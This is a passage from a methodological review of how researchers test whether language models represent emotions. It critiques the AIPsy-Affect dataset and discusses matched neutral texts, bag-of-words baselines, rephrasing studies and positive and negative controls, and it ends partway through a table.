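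Both are good arguments against leaked emotion names, but neither shows that a model has to understand the situation, because words like "died" and "wrong" can also mark a text as emotional. The negative share of a text, as measured by VADER, averages 0.031 for emotional texts and 0.011 for neutral ones. A probe that responded only to negative words would pick out many emotional texts without distinguishing between emotions. Keeman created positive versions of his situations by reversing their outcomes, which may also explain the odd medians. For example, an amazement text about a medical failure may mention death before the patient recovers.

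The NRC lexicon gives a more favourable result. Words that it associates with an emotion make up 6.0% of the emotional texts and 7.1% of the neutral ones, or about five words against almost six in a text of 82 words. Keeman takes the lower figure as a sign that his rule worked, and it does count against the idea that the emotional texts are full of emotion words. But a classifier can learn from a shortage of these words as well as from an excess.

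He also tested whether the eight NRC categories vary with the target emotion. Six showed no significant variation. The other two, anger and trust, had *p*-values of 0.025 and 0.042, but neither would remain significant after a standard correction for running eight tests. This is reasonable evidence that a simple count of emotion-related words does not identify which emotion a text is about.

### Why the classifier scored below chance

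The classifier's first choice was the intended emotion 82.5 per cent of the time on the keyword-rich texts, but only 5.2 per cent of the time on AIPsy-Affect. The way Keeman scored the classifier could partly explain the second figure.

If "probability of emotion" means one minus the probability of a neutral class, then the classifier gave "neutral" an average probability of 0.561 on the emotional texts. "Neutral" is never the right answer for those texts, so the classifier was wrong whenever it ranked "neutral" first. Keeman's chance level of 14.3 per cent is based on the assumption that the classifier picks evenly among seven labels.

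Keeman also reports that the classifier's probability was concentrated on disgust for most of the target emotions. Suppose the classifier chose "neutral" for 60 per cent of the texts, spread evenly over the emotions, and "disgust" for the rest. It would be right only about the loathing texts it labelled "disgust". These would be one in eight of the remaining 40 per cent, or 5 per cent of all the texts, which is almost exactly the accuracy Keeman found. A fairer test would ignore "neutral" and take the highest-scoring emotion. The classifier might still do badly, but it would no longer look worse than guessing.

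The classifier has seven labels for eight emotions, and Keeman doesn't say which label counted as correct for which emotion. If one label is "neutral", only six remain. On the keyword-rich set, the classifier got 82.5 per cent of the emotional texts right, or 66 of 80. With ten texts per emotion, it could have got at most 60 right if each of the six labels had been correct for only one emotion. Keeman must therefore have accepted the same label for more than one emotion, perhaps "joy" for both ecstasy and admiration. Without the full mapping, readers can't tell how many of the classifier's mistakes were confusions between emotions and how many followed from the mapping.

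The drop from 82.5 to 5.2 per cent also cannot measure the effect of removing emotion words, because the two sets differ in author, narrator and style too. Keeman could isolate the effect by adding one sentence, such as "He was furious", to each of his rage texts, and an equivalent sentence to the texts for other emotions. If the classifier then identified the right emotion, the missing emotion words would explain most of the drop. If it still chose "neutral" or "disgust", the texts' length or style would be the more likely cause.

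### The missing trained baseline

Keeman guarantees that a model's activations cannot separate an emotional text from its neutral partner by the presence of emotion keywords, and the checks support this. But he also makes a much stronger claim, that the emotion is "encoded in the situation, not in the vocabulary". A lexicon covers only the words on its list, with the ratings its makers gave them. To find out whether vocabulary separates the two groups of texts, a researcher has to train a classifier on those texts to learn which words distinguish them.

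The usual tool is a bag-of-words classifier, which counts how often each word occurs in a text and ignores word order. It works like a linear probe, but with word counts in place of activations, and training gives each word a weight. Keeman reports no such classifier for AIPsy-Affect.

A trained classifier could tell the rage text about the college fund from its neutral version by the words "thrown", "zero" and "withdrawal" in the first and "sorted", "grown", "deposits" and "automatic" in the second. One pair proves little, but Keeman made all 192 neutral texts in the same way, by replacing loss, threat and violation with something routine, and may well have used the same words for routine events repeatedly. If so, the classifier would have learned to recognise those words.

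Words about a text's topic could also help a model categorise its emotion. After three rounds of collecting texts, Troiano and colleagues noticed that many writers described death and illness for sadness, and births and passed exams for joy. A model could guess the emotion in many of these texts from the topic alone. The researchers then began giving writers lists of forbidden topics, such as reckless driving for anger and rotten food for disgust. Keeman's design reduces this problem by placing every emotion in all six domains, though the same kind of event could still recur for an emotion within a domain.

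VADER's AUROC of 0.69 shows that vocabulary carries some information, even though VADER's word ratings weren't tuned to these texts. A classifier trained on word counts might do far better. If it reached 0.99, a near-perfect probe score on the same texts would be no evidence that the model understands situations, since counting words would be enough. If it reached only 0.75, vocabulary could not explain most of the probe's success, and Keeman's case would be much stronger.

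Poor performance by a baseline classifier would need a second look, because some words in the test texts would never have appeared in training. If "died" appeared in training but "funeral" did not, the classifier could not use "funeral" to predict the emotion. Researchers can partly solve this by representing words with similar meanings as similar vectors and training the classifier on the average vector for each text. This still ignores word order, but it makes better use of a small dataset.

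An appendix to *Whether, Not Which* comes close to providing a baseline. Keeman tests a probe on vivid but unemotional texts and remarks that at layer 0, which he identifies with the token embeddings, the probe is "effectively a bag-of-words classifier". This can't be quite right, because his procedure takes the vector at the colon after "Answer". Before the first layer, that vector represents only the colon, so a probe would give every text the same score. But the layer-0 scores he reports differ between texts, so either his layer 0 comes after the model has mixed in information from earlier words, or he used a different vector there. He also doesn't report how well the layer-0 probe separates the emotional texts from the neutral ones, which a comparison would need.

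The older paper's other evidence comes from short word lists, with about 20 to 25 terms for each of six emotions and about 35 each for positive and negative valence. Keeman argues from these lists that the probes' success cannot come from word cues that a bag-of-words sentiment classifier could use. The argument works for classifiers limited to the roughly 200 listed words, but not for one that can also learn from unlisted words such as "withdrawal" or "urn".

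It is fair to treat "urn" as a confound even though human readers also recognise grief from the urn, because readers combine it with the rest of the scene. An urn in a potter's shop window does not suggest grief, and a tyrant's death suggests different emotions from a dog's. Texts that use the same words in different arrangements would directly test whether a model also combines words in this way. For example, "The brother who had robbed Anna forgave her" and "Anna forgave the brother who had robbed her" contain exactly the same words, so no bag-of-words classifier could tell them apart, though the first describes an insult and the second a reconciliation.

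### Rephrasing until a model fails

Sosea and Caragea had five students rephrase texts to make the emotion less explicit while keeping the meaning and the emotion. The students worked on the texts that BERT had classified correctly in two test sets, 1,745 comments from GoEmotions and 1,603 texts from CancerEmo, a collection of posts from an online health forum. After each attempt, the student saw BERT's confidence in the correct label, and stopped when BERT gave a wrong answer or after four attempts.

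One text labelled "sadness" described a man whose wife had left him, who felt "just broken" and had relapsed after seven years clean. BERT's confidence in "sadness" fell from 0.78 for the original to 0.23 for the fourth version, in which the man wrote that his wife not wanting to be with him "has led me to pick up my old habits". For some texts, a small change was enough to lower the confidence. Replacing "thank you" with "shout out to you" lowered BERT's confidence in "gratitude" from 0.99 to 0.21.

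The researchers measured performance by F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of an emotion's cases that a model finds with the share of its answers for that emotion that are correct.

| Version of the GoEmotions test set | BERT | ChatGPT, without examples |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| After one rephrasing | 0.49 | 0.55 |
| After two | 0.23 | 0.39 |
| After three | 0.11 | 0.22 |
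| After four | 0.05 | 0.17 |

The students kept rewriting until BERT failed, so its fall to 0.05 is not a finding about BERT. The final test set also includes the 1,322 comments that BERT misclassified from the start, and some of these may have doubtful labels. ChatGPT's result is more informative, since no one chose the rephrasings to defeat it. Rewording alone does not seem to cause such a drop. When Sosea and Caragea translated the texts into German and back, which left most of the emotion words in place, BERT's F1 fell only to 0.55.

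They conclude that models often rely on surface cues and lack an understanding of emotion, but their own counts complicate this conclusion. At the fourth rephrasing, there was still about one emotion word matching the label for every three texts, roughly half as many as at the first. Over all the rephrasings, the number of texts without emotion cues rose to 2.5 times the original figure, but the number with misleading cues also doubled. For example, "amazing, I love when the rules change just before the deadline" uses positive words to express anger. A model that fails on this sentence may have missed the sarcasm, which is a different weakness from needing the word "angry".

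Some rephrasings may also have lost part of the emotion. The first version of the text about the wife already drops "broken" and "not seeing a point anymore", which removes much of the despair. Sosea and Caragea had outside annotators check 175 texts from each set for meaning and emotion, and report a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.75, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. This is more human checking than AIPsy-Affect has had, although it covers only a sample.

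### What each method selects for

Masking keeps ordinary texts about ordinary events, including those whose emotion is hard to guess without the masked word. Keeman's method favours situations dramatic enough to convey an emotion without naming it, such as the theft of a college fund. Because the events alone must convey the emotion, words for striking events may replace emotion names as clues. Rephrasing texts until BERT fails favours texts that BERT handles badly, including those with missing cues, sarcasm or emotions that the rewriting has weakened.

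The same probe result therefore means different things on different datasets. A high score on Sosea and Caragea's texts would be impressive because the students had removed or reversed many of the easy clues, but a low score could be due to the labels. On AIPsy-Affect, a high score in affect detection has more possible explanations. A low score there would be more informative, because the emotional and neutral texts differ so plainly.

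Researchers could combine the two approaches by replacing BERT in the rephrasing procedure with a bag-of-words classifier. They would train it on the emotional and neutral texts, find the words with the largest weights, and rewrite both groups to balance those words. Then they would train a new classifier and repeat until it did little better than chance. Because this classifier ignores context, its failure would be evidence about vocabulary specifically, unlike BERT's failure. The final test should use new texts written to the same rules, since repeated rewriting might lower the classifier's accuracy only on the texts used to train it. Human readers would also need to confirm that the emotional texts still conveyed their emotion.

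## Pairing each emotional text with a neutral one

Two groups of texts can use equally bland words and still differ in topic, characters and plot. *The Echo Amplifies the Knowledge* (2026) compares eight texts about emotions such as hope, grief and rage with eight about subjects such as scheduling, cooking and the weather. Using a sparse autoencoder, which splits an activation vector into many separate features, it identifies 310 features at one layer that respond strongly to the emotional texts and hardly at all to the neutral ones. The study treats these features as the model's emotional vocabulary. But because the two sets are unmatched, a feature for family members, or for stories as opposed to factual descriptions, could pass the same test.

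The usual remedy is to write a neutral partner for each emotional text, with the same people, place and objects. If two texts differ only in emotion, any difference in the model's activations on them must depend on the emotion. Keeman relies on this argument for AIPsy-Affect and considers the pairing its most important methodological asset. The argument is valid, but few pairs of texts differ only in emotion.

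### What averaging over pairs cancels

Let *h*(*E*ᵢ) and *h*(*N*ᵢ) be the activation vectors for the emotional and the neutral text of pair *i*. Both contain a contribution from the scene they share, and subtraction removes it:

*d*ᵢ = *h*(*E*ᵢ) − *h*(*N*ᵢ) = *e* + *o*ᵢ + *n*ᵢ

Here *e* is the contribution of the emotion, *o*ᵢ the contribution of any other differences between the two texts, and *n*ᵢ noise, meaning accidents of wording that push the activations in no particular direction. The term *o*ᵢ has a part *c* that is the same in every pair and a part *r*ᵢ that varies at random from pair to pair. The average over many pairs is then

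mean(*d*) = *e* + *c* + mean(*r*) + mean(*n*)

The last two terms shrink with the square root of the number of pairs, so averaging 192 pairs reduces them about fourteenfold but leaves *c* unchanged. Suppose that, along some direction, emotion adds 2 units, short sentences add 1 unit in every pair, and everything else varies with a standard deviation of 7. A single pair would give 3, plus or minus 7, and the average of 192 pairs would give 3, plus or minus 0.5. With more pairs, the estimate would get closer to 3, even though emotion adds only 2.

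Averaging the 192 differences gives the same vector as subtracting the average neutral activation from the average emotional one. Changing which neutral text is paired with which emotional text would therefore leave an emotion vector unchanged. Matching helps because both sets contain the same scenes, so the difference between the averages can't come from one set having different scenes than the other.

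Keeping partners together matters in a statistical test because it removes the variation between scenes. Keeman tested the scores from VADER and the GoEmotions classifier both by pooling the texts and by comparing each text with its own partner. Pairing lowered the *p*-value from about 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻²⁴ for the classifier and from about 10⁻¹⁰ to 10⁻¹⁴ for VADER's word ratings, so it also made the difference in vocabulary easier to detect.

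The equation also assumes that an emotion adds the same vector to every scene. A transformer may well respond differently to theft by a brother than to theft by a stranger, in which case *e* is an average over scenes. Over all of AIPsy-Affect, *e* is also an average over eight emotions. Rage and ecstasy should shift valence in opposite directions, so their average will mostly keep what they have in common, such as intensity or the fact that something remarkable has happened.

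### The emptied college fund

Keeman prints one pair in full. In the rage text, a father has thrown papers on the floor after the statement for his daughter's college fund showed that nothing is left. His brother signed for six withdrawals over nine months, each just small enough to escape reporting. He made the last one the same week he sat at the father's table and urged him to put more into the fund. The father picks up the phone, puts it down and picks it up again.

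In the neutral text, the father has sorted the papers on the table. The fund has grown four per cent in a quarter. His brother co-signed the original account. It has received six automatic deposits over nine months, the last in the week the two men met for dinner. The father picks up his phone to check the fund online, puts the phone down and adds the figures to a spreadsheet.

The pair holds a lot constant. Both texts have the father, the daughter, the brother, the statement, the phone and six transactions over nine months. By Keeman's count they are 82 and 81 words long. These things change:

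| | Rage text | Neutral text |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | The fund is empty | The fund has grown |
| Wrongdoing | The brother took the money and hid it | None |
| Stakes | The daughter's education | Nothing is at risk |
| Surprise | The father discovers a betrayal | Everything is as expected |
| Behaviour | He throws papers and hesitates over a call | He sorts papers and updates a spreadsheet |
| Sentences | Eight, three of them fragments | Six, one of them a fragment |

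The neutral text is also slightly good news, because the fund has grown. A version in which the balance stayed the same would have been closer to neutral.

According to Keeman, the neutral versions preserve the sentence structure of the originals, but the neutral version of the rage text doesn't. The rage text ends with three five-word sentences, and the neutral text ends with a single 24-word sentence. A model could tell the two apart by their full stops alone. Writers often use short sentences in tense scenes, and may do so without noticing.

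One pair cannot show whether the difference in style occurs throughout the set, but the texts are public, so anyone can count the sentences. If the emotional and neutral texts in a pair were equally likely to have more sentences, the emotional text would have more in about 96 of the 192 pairs (ignoring ties). A count of 111 or more would be significant at the 5 per cent level, and sentence length would then be part of *c*.

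The pairing therefore rules out emotion words as the explanation for a probe's success, but the two texts still differ in other ways. Keeman acknowledges some of these differences. He notes that stories about admiration and amazement are naturally engaging, so their neutral partners may lack interest as well as emotion, and he supplies separate texts to test for vividness. He also says the pairing controls for dehumanising phrases in the loathing texts, such as calling a child a "scheduling problem". It would do so only if the neutral partner kept the phrase, but his rules for writing partners remove moral transgression.

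### Which differences belong to the emotion

To make a scene neutral, Keeman removes its "stakes, violation, threat, loss, moral transgression", which is close to a list of appraisals. On a strong version of appraisal theory, rage at the brother is partly the judgement that he did something wrong and that it matters. So no neutral text could keep the theft, the damage to the daughter and the father's judgement of both while removing only the rage. It would be unfair to call these differences confounds in the way sentence fragments are.

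But an appraisal is somebody's judgement of an event. If the father had left the statement unopened, the text could report the same theft and he would feel nothing about it. A model that represented only that someone had been wronged could separate Keeman's rage texts from their partners just as well as a model that represented the father's rage. To tell these models apart, a researcher would need to pair the rage text with the version in which the statement is unopened. Even that pair would test only for the character's emotion, since a reader who knows about the theft may be angry on his behalf.

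For the other differences, it helps to ask whether the feature can occur without the emotion and the emotion without the feature. Fragments occur in shopping lists, and people can describe their rage in long sentences. Surprise is also separable, because the father could have suspected his brother for years. The empty fund is separable too, because it would be no cause for anger if the money had paid for the daughter's degree. Thrown papers are a harder case because some theorists count expressive behaviour as a component of an emotion. But a student may throw papers in the air after a final exam, and a furious man may sit still, so it is safer to treat the behaviour as a clue to rage and test it separately.

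A researcher could separate these bundled differences by giving each rage text several partners. In one, the bank blocks the withdrawals, so there is wrongdoing but no loss. In another, a market crash empties the fund, so the money is gone but nobody stole it. In a third, the father has known about the theft for months. If the model's activations on the rage text differed greatly from those on the crash version but hardly at all from those on the blocked version, the model would be responding more to wrongdoing than to loss. AIPsy-Affect has 24 rage texts, so writing these three partners and the unopened-statement version for each would take 96 new texts.

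How much of this work is necessary depends on the claim. Stakes and wrongdoing can be part of what the probe measures if the claim is only that a model distinguishes emotionally significant events from routine ones, but not if the claim is that the model represents rage.

### Sharing only the topic

A looser kind of matching gives every emotion the same topics but lets the rest of each story vary. Sofroniew and colleagues did this in Anthropic's April 2026 study, and Hollowell (2026) repeated it with Google's Gemma-2-27B in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*. Hollowell had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write twelve stories for each combination of 100 topics and 171 emotions, or 205,200 in all. Because the topics are the same for every emotion, they can't explain differences between the emotions' averages, though characters, events and outcomes still can.

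Hollowell also copied a statistical clean-up from the original study. He recorded the model's activations on 500 neutral dialogues, found the leading directions that together accounted for half of their variation, and removed those directions from every emotion vector. This removed 18 per cent of the variance in the emotion vectors. The method can remove only differences that also occur among neutral dialogues. Formality might be one, but neutral dialogues rarely differ in whether they involve betrayal, so betrayal's contribution to the vectors would mostly remain.

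Hollowell's vectors certainly still reflected word choice. He computed a second set from the token embeddings, which represent tokens before the model's first layer combines them. An average of embeddings works much like the bag-of-words baseline that AIPsy-Affect lacks. The main valence axis of these embedding vectors correlated 0.48 with human ratings of how pleasant the emotions are, compared with 0.72 two-thirds of the way through the model. Yet when Hollowell checked 300 of the stories, he found none that named its own emotion. For arousal, the correlation rose from 0.18 in the embeddings to 0.67, so word choice explains much less of that result.

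Topic matching lets researchers produce varied stories in larger numbers than anyone could with hand-written pairs. But they can no longer list what differs between two texts, as they can in the college fund example.

### Rewriting the same facts in another tone

Keeman changes what happens and forbids emotion words. *Reading with Intent* (Reichman, Avsian and Heck, 2025) does almost the reverse. It used language models to rewrite 370,920 Wikipedia passages in eleven tones, including anger, envy, fear and sarcasm. The facts were supposed to stay the same while the writer's apparent feelings about them changed, so an angry version should not add a theft. The paper describes no ban on words that name the feeling.

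*Emotions Where Art Thou* (2025), by the same researchers, uses these rewrites to look for emotion in model activations. Reichman and colleagues reason that if emotion is the largest structured difference among the texts, the activations should vary most along directions of emotion. Their result in Llama 3.1 gives this some support. The direction of greatest variation had happiness, surprise and excitement at one end and anger and fear at the other. This looks like valence and would be hard to explain by the length of the texts.

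However, rewriting also changes a passage's length and wording. The rewritten passages were about 20 words longer on average. Reichman and colleagues also compared word frequencies using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and grows as they become less alike. The divergence was 0.3 for single words, 4 for pairs of adjacent words and 11 for groups of three. They attribute the new word combinations to the change of tone, but some may come from phrasing typical of the language models. Because people wrote the Wikipedia passages and models wrote all the emotional versions, a probe that compared the two could succeed by detecting machine-written prose. Comparing one emotion with another largely avoids this problem, because the researchers assigned passages at random to the same five models for every tone.

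The rewriting can also fail. Zhang and Zhong told their model to keep the factual content of neutral Reddit comments and add an emotion, unless a comment was too short to carry one. Their rewrites, too, were longer than the originals, because the model added descriptive language. The model then classified the rewrites and labelled 22 per cent of those in the final corpus neutral (26,371 of roughly 119,500).

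### Adding a version that is reworded but not emotional

Two versions of a text are not enough to separate the effect of the emotion from the effect of rewriting. To solve this, Dokme, Reichman and Heck (2026) added further versions in *TEMPER*. They rewrote 900 maths and science problems in six emotions, keeping the quantities fixed. Mathematics suits this purpose because the correct answer can be used to check whether the rewriting preserved the facts.

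In one problem, Elvis drives west from his house for five hours and then east for eight, at 18 miles per hour, and the question is how far he is from home (54 miles). The disgust version has him "slobber his way back east" at a "pathetic" speed on two "nauseating" trips. On this version, Qwen-2.5-3B, a small model, answered 234, the total distance he drove. It answered correctly when the problem instead had harmless words added, such as "steadily" and "promptly", that made it almost as long as the disgust version.

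Across 18 models, the emotional versions lowered accuracy by 2 to 10 percentage points, while the padded paraphrases had no consistent effect. Dokme and colleagues also measured how far each version moved the final-layer activations of four models from those for the original problem. The emotional versions moved them three to four times as far as versions converted back to neutral language, and the paraphrases moved them even less. In the equation, a paraphrase contributes the part of *c* that comes from rewording and added length, without *e*. Its effect was small, so rewording and added length cannot explain most of the shift.

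Some of the effects attributed to emotion may also come from rare or revolting words, such as "slobber" and "nauseating". Dokme and colleagues tested archaic and bureaucratic versions, which did not lower accuracy, and a version with gross content but no emotion words, which lowered it by about 3.5 points. Disgusting content may therefore account for some of the drop in accuracy, even without expressed emotion. But they did not measure activations for these extra versions. The 12,600 activation vectors per model come from 14 versions of each problem: the original, six emotional ones, six neutralised ones and one paraphrase. An archaic version might have moved the activations as far as an emotional one.

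A linear probe also identified the emotional versions almost perfectly. But the paraphrases, which expressed no emotion, formed their own cluster too. A model's activations can therefore separate two versions of the same text for reasons unrelated to emotion, and a high probe score on matched pairs does not rule those reasons out.

The strength of these rewrites is that readers can check both the emotion and the mathematics. By majority vote, human raters recognised the intended emotion in 87 per cent of a sample, although only in 55 per cent of the anger texts, and judged that the mathematics was preserved in all of them. The weakness is that the events described don't cause the emotion. Nothing disgusting happens to Elvis, and few people would describe a drive this way. A model might respond strongly to this kind of writing and still fail to detect the grief in a plain account of a death.

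### Changing a few words, or one number

Researchers in language processing had tried tighter matching some years earlier. In 2019, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton asked crowdworkers to reverse the sentiment of film reviews while changing as little else as possible. Classifiers trained only on the original reviews were sensitive to irrelevant features, such as mentions of a film's genre. In 2020, Gardner and colleagues proposed that dataset makers edit their own test examples in a similar way, and called the resulting groups contrast sets.

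A minimal edit of the college fund story might change only where the money went. If the brother had transferred it to the university to pay the daughter's fees, the empty fund and the signed form could stay, but the thrown papers would have to be cut because the father would have no reason to throw them. The shared text has to make sense with both endings, so it can contain little that depends on either, and only a few words convey the emotion. If those words recur across the set, with "stole" in the emotional texts and "paid" in the neutral ones, a probe can learn just those words.

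Sofroniew and colleagues avoided differences in wording by changing only a number. They had computed emotion vectors from stories, and they used six short prompts to test whether the vectors responded to meaning. In one prompt, the speaker reports taking the painkiller Tylenol for back pain, and the amount ranges from an ordinary dose of 500 milligrams to a dangerous 8,000. For each amount, the researchers measured how closely the activation at the last token aligned with the vectors for "afraid", "happy", "sad" and "calm". In Claude Sonnet 4.5, alignment with "afraid" rose with the dose. It also rose in another prompt as the number of hours without food increased.

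Hong (2026), in *Reproduction Report (Part 1)*, found both trends again in Llama 3.1 8B. Across six prompts and four emotions, 19 of the 24 trends ran in the expected direction. The rank correlation between the number and the vector's response had an absolute value above 0.7 in 20 of the 24, so at least one strong trend ran opposite to the expected direction.

Nineteen of the 24 trends went in the right direction, compared with about 12 if the directions had been random. The trends are not independent, however, so the evidence is closer to six tests than to 24. A model that responded only to the news getting worse would probably move towards "afraid" and "sad" and away from "happy" and "calm" all at once, and would get four trends right for each prompt.

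Hong describes the responses as cosine similarities but reports values from −1.5 to 2.0, outside the possible range of −1 to 1. He probably plotted projections, which also depend on the length of the activation vector. Rank correlations don't depend on the scale, so the main trends may well be sound, but differences in vector length from one number to the next could have changed some rankings.

No other design here controls the wording so closely. Emotion words, sentence structure, characters and style stay the same, so they cannot explain a trend. The size of the number still could, because the vector for "afraid" might respond to larger numbers regardless of what they count. To rule this out, a researcher needs some prompts in which a larger number is good news, such as the number of pupils who passed an exam. If the vector responds to what the number means, its activation should fall as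 that number rises.

Even a perfect set of such prompts could not show exactly what the "afraid" vector responds to. The speaker with back pain may not know that 8,000 milligrams is dangerous, and nothing in the sentence shows fear, so the vector may be responding to the danger, the reader's alarm, or the emotion the speaker ought to feel. Longer texts could separate these by describing a frightened speaker who took a safe dose and a calm one who took too much, but the texts would then differ in more than the dose.

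## Positive and negative controls

Researchers can use controls to test, one at a time, for the differences that remain between matched texts. A control is a case where the researcher knows in advance how the instrument should behave. A positive control contains the property the researcher wants to measure, so a working instrument must respond to it. A negative control lacks that property but contains something that could be mistaken for it, so an instrument that measures only the property must not respond.

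### Why a result needs both

If a probe for vigilance gets an AUROC of 0.5, the model may not represent vigilance, or the researcher may have read the wrong token or used too few texts. A positive control can separate these explanations. In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), researchers altered models' activations and tested whether the models could report the change. A model's failure to report it would have meant little if the change had left no trace, so they also trained a linear probe to detect it. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the probe was right on 95.8 per cent of held-out cases, compared with 50 per cent by chance, so there was something for the model to report. They also tested a model fine-tuned to report such changes, to check that their procedure would register a report if a model made one.

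A positive result needs a negative control. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 twelve messages, each describing a situation that suggests an emotion without naming it, such as a dog's death or an eviction notice. The emotion vectors generally responded to the matching situations, but the vector for "loving" responded to all twelve, including one in which somebody is breaking into the user's apartment. Sofroniew and colleagues consider this consistent with a tendency to give empathetic replies. They may be right, but all twelve messages are emotional, so this test alone can't show whether the vector would respond to an unemotional message, such as a request for a spreadsheet formula.

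Passing one kind of control means little without the other. *Beyond the BLUE I* (2026), a paper on analysing astronomical surveys, points out that a method with no sensitivity passes every test in which the right answer is "no effect". A probe that gave every text a score of 0.04, for example, would pass any number of negative controls. *Routing Probes Can Improve Without New Information* (2026) gives an example of failure on each kind of control, from tests of whether a probe improved when signals from inside a network were added. One comparison method reported an improvement in 28 of 50 runs in which the added signals were pure noise. Another gave no false alarms but missed a weak planted signal in all 20 runs.

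### The vivid unemotional texts

Keeman acknowledges that the emotional texts in his earlier set were rich in sensory detail while their neutral partners were comparatively flat, so a probe could have separated them by vividness. To test this, he wrote 24 vivid texts without emotion, on subjects such as calibrating a spectrometer, tidal flats, a morning market and growing vines. They averaged 104.5 words, against 115.8 for the emotional texts. He then trained a probe on all 96 emotional texts and their 96 neutral partners, and applied it unchanged to the 24 new texts.

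| Texts | Number | Mean P(emotional) |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional, used to train the probe | 96 | 0.999 |
| Neutral partners, used to train the probe | 96 | 0.001 |
| Vivid and unemotional, all | 24 | 0.040 |
| – routine procedures | 6 | 0.003 |
| – technical processes | 6 | 0.012 |
| – commercial scenes | 6 | 0.030 |
| – natural environments | 6 | 0.113 |

The probe classed none of the 24 as emotional. The highest score, 0.34, went to a description of a salt flat.

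Finding no errors in 24 texts does not mean that the error rate is zero. If the probe misclassified a proportion *q* of all such texts, it would get 24 in a row right with probability (1 − *q*)²⁴. This falls to 0.05 when

*q* = 1 − 0.05^(1/24) ≈ 0.117

The true error rate could therefore be as high as about 12 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. This calculation treats the texts as a random sample of vivid unemotional writing, although one author chose them all. Even so, a probe that detected vividness should have classed most of the 24 texts as emotional, which is far more than 12 per cent. For landscapes, which scored highest, the true rate could be as high as 39 per cent, because there were no errors but only six texts.

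The score of 0.999 for the emotional texts is less informative than it looks, because the probe was trained on those texts. Keeman describes the difference between this score and the 0.040 for the vivid texts as a 25-fold margin, but only the vivid texts were new to the probe. Held-out emotional texts would probably also have scored high, given the AUROC of 1.000 he reports for affect detection. Hollowell's test of his 171 emotion vectors has the same problem. Every vector responded more strongly to stories about its own emotion than to a baseline of ordinary text, by a median of 2.08 standard deviations, but he had made the vectors from those stories.

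Keeman ran the vividness test on only one of his six models, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. The other five might give the same result, but they differ in size and training.

For AIPsy-Affect, Keeman increased the number of vivid texts to 48, on subjects including a lathe machining brass and a vessel in coastal waters. No errors in 48 texts would lower the upper limit on the error rate from 12 to about 6 per cent. Keeman writes that a probe which responds to the emotional texts but not to these is detecting affect, but this doesn't follow, because he also left out human stakes, dealings between people and moral questions. In the earlier vivid texts, he excluded urgency and physical danger too. A probe that detects human trouble would pass the test without detecting emotion, because it would respond to the emptied college fund but not to the lathe or the father whose fund has grown.

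How much a negative control can reveal depends on how close it is to the construct. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) computed a direction for pain in Llama-3.1-8B and compared it with other directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. The similarity was at most 0.03 for three neutral topics (the ocean, bread and music), but 0.16 for anger and 0.24 for joy. With only the neutral topics as controls, the pain direction would have looked specific to pain. Part of the contrast may come from the different sentence templates used for topics and emotions. But the direction for calm was built in the same way as those for joy and anger, and its similarity to pain was 0.00. This would fit an overlap based on arousal, which is high in joy and anger and low in calm. The vivid texts are also an easy test, because a lathe is as unrelated to rage as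 bread is to pain.

The vivid technical texts can test whether a probe relies on words that VADER rates as negative, although Keeman did not intend them to. These texts contain such words, including "error" and "block". By Keeman's figures, a vivid text has a more negative VADER score than a neutral one in about 68 per cent of pairs, almost the same as the 69 per cent for emotional texts. A probe that relied on VADER's negative words would therefore also respond to the vivid texts. If it gives them low scores, those words are a less likely explanation for its response to the emotional texts, though it could still be responding to stronger words such as "died".

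### The moderate texts as a graded control

The 48 moderate texts allow a stricter test than a yes-or-no control, because an instrument that measures the strength of emotion should score them between the neutral and peak texts. Keeman wrote them by making the events less serious, less certain or more distant in time. A moderate rage text describes something closer to the irritation of a bad workday than to fury that ends a relationship. The classifier trained on GoEmotions ranked the three groups in the expected order, with an average probability of emotion of 0.236 for the neutral texts, 0.287 for the moderate texts and 0.439 for the peak texts. The moderate average is only about a quarter of the way from neutral to peak.

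These averages are not directly comparable, because the peak and neutral texts cover six domains and the moderate ones only the first three. If the peak texts averaged 0.35 in those three domains and 0.53 in the others, their overall average would still be 0.44, but the gap between peak and moderate texts in the same domains would be 0.06 instead of 0.15. The fair comparison is between peak and moderate texts with the same emotion and domain. Each of these 24 combinations has four peak texts and two moderate ones. Keeman recommends this comparison but doesn't report its result.

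Moderate texts are harder to compare fairly with neutral ones because they have no neutral partners. A researcher could use the 96 neutral texts from the first three domains, which would keep the kind of situation constant but not the characters, objects or events. Writing 48 new neutral partners would solve this.

Even a fair comparison would not show that the gradient comes from emotion. VADER's word ratings also produce a gradient, with peak texts scoring more negative than neutral ones in 69 per cent of pairs and moderate texts in about 58 per cent. Making the events less serious reduces the stakes as well as the emotion, so a detector of serious events would rank the three groups in the same order. A researcher could separate emotion from stakes by keeping the event fixed and varying the feeling. For example, the brother could steal the same sum from a father who is furious, one who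 is annoyed, and one who stopped caring about money years ago.

Probes may also saturate. If the sum *w* · *h* + *b* in a linear probe is 8 for one text and 16 for another, both probabilities round to 1.000. The peak and moderate texts could then get the same probability even though their sums are far apart. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (2026) recommends a "severity ladder" of cases, including some to which the instrument responds about half the time, and a continuous measure if the response jumps straight from off to on. For a linear probe, the sum itself can be that measure.

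Prompts in which only a number changes provide a more tightly controlled gradient. *From Stories to Features* (2026) repeats the Tylenol test from Sofroniew and colleagues in three open models, with doses from 1,000 to 9,000 milligrams, and adds prompts about cough syrup and ibuprofen. It also uses a step count as a negative control for larger numbers alone. The displayed vectors rose with the doses in all three models. However, the researchers chose which vectors to display by subtracting each one's change for the steps from its average rise for the three drugs. Vectors chosen this way are likely to pass the step test, since failing it would have lowered their chance of selection. A fairer test would use the Tylenol and step prompts to choose the vectors, then try them on a new drug and a new harmless quantity.

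### Rival explanations and their controls

Keido Labs, Keeman's laboratory, says on its website that validation requires researchers to rule out alternative explanations before claiming a finding. The table applies this standard to affect detection with AIPsy-Affect. For each alternative explanation that the dataset doesn't fully exclude, the table lists a possible control text that has the relevant feature but should leave readers unmoved.

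| Rival explanation | Control in AIPsy-Affect | Text that would fill the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Emotion words | Ban on words that name the target emotion | – |
| Length | Neutral partners of about the same length | – |
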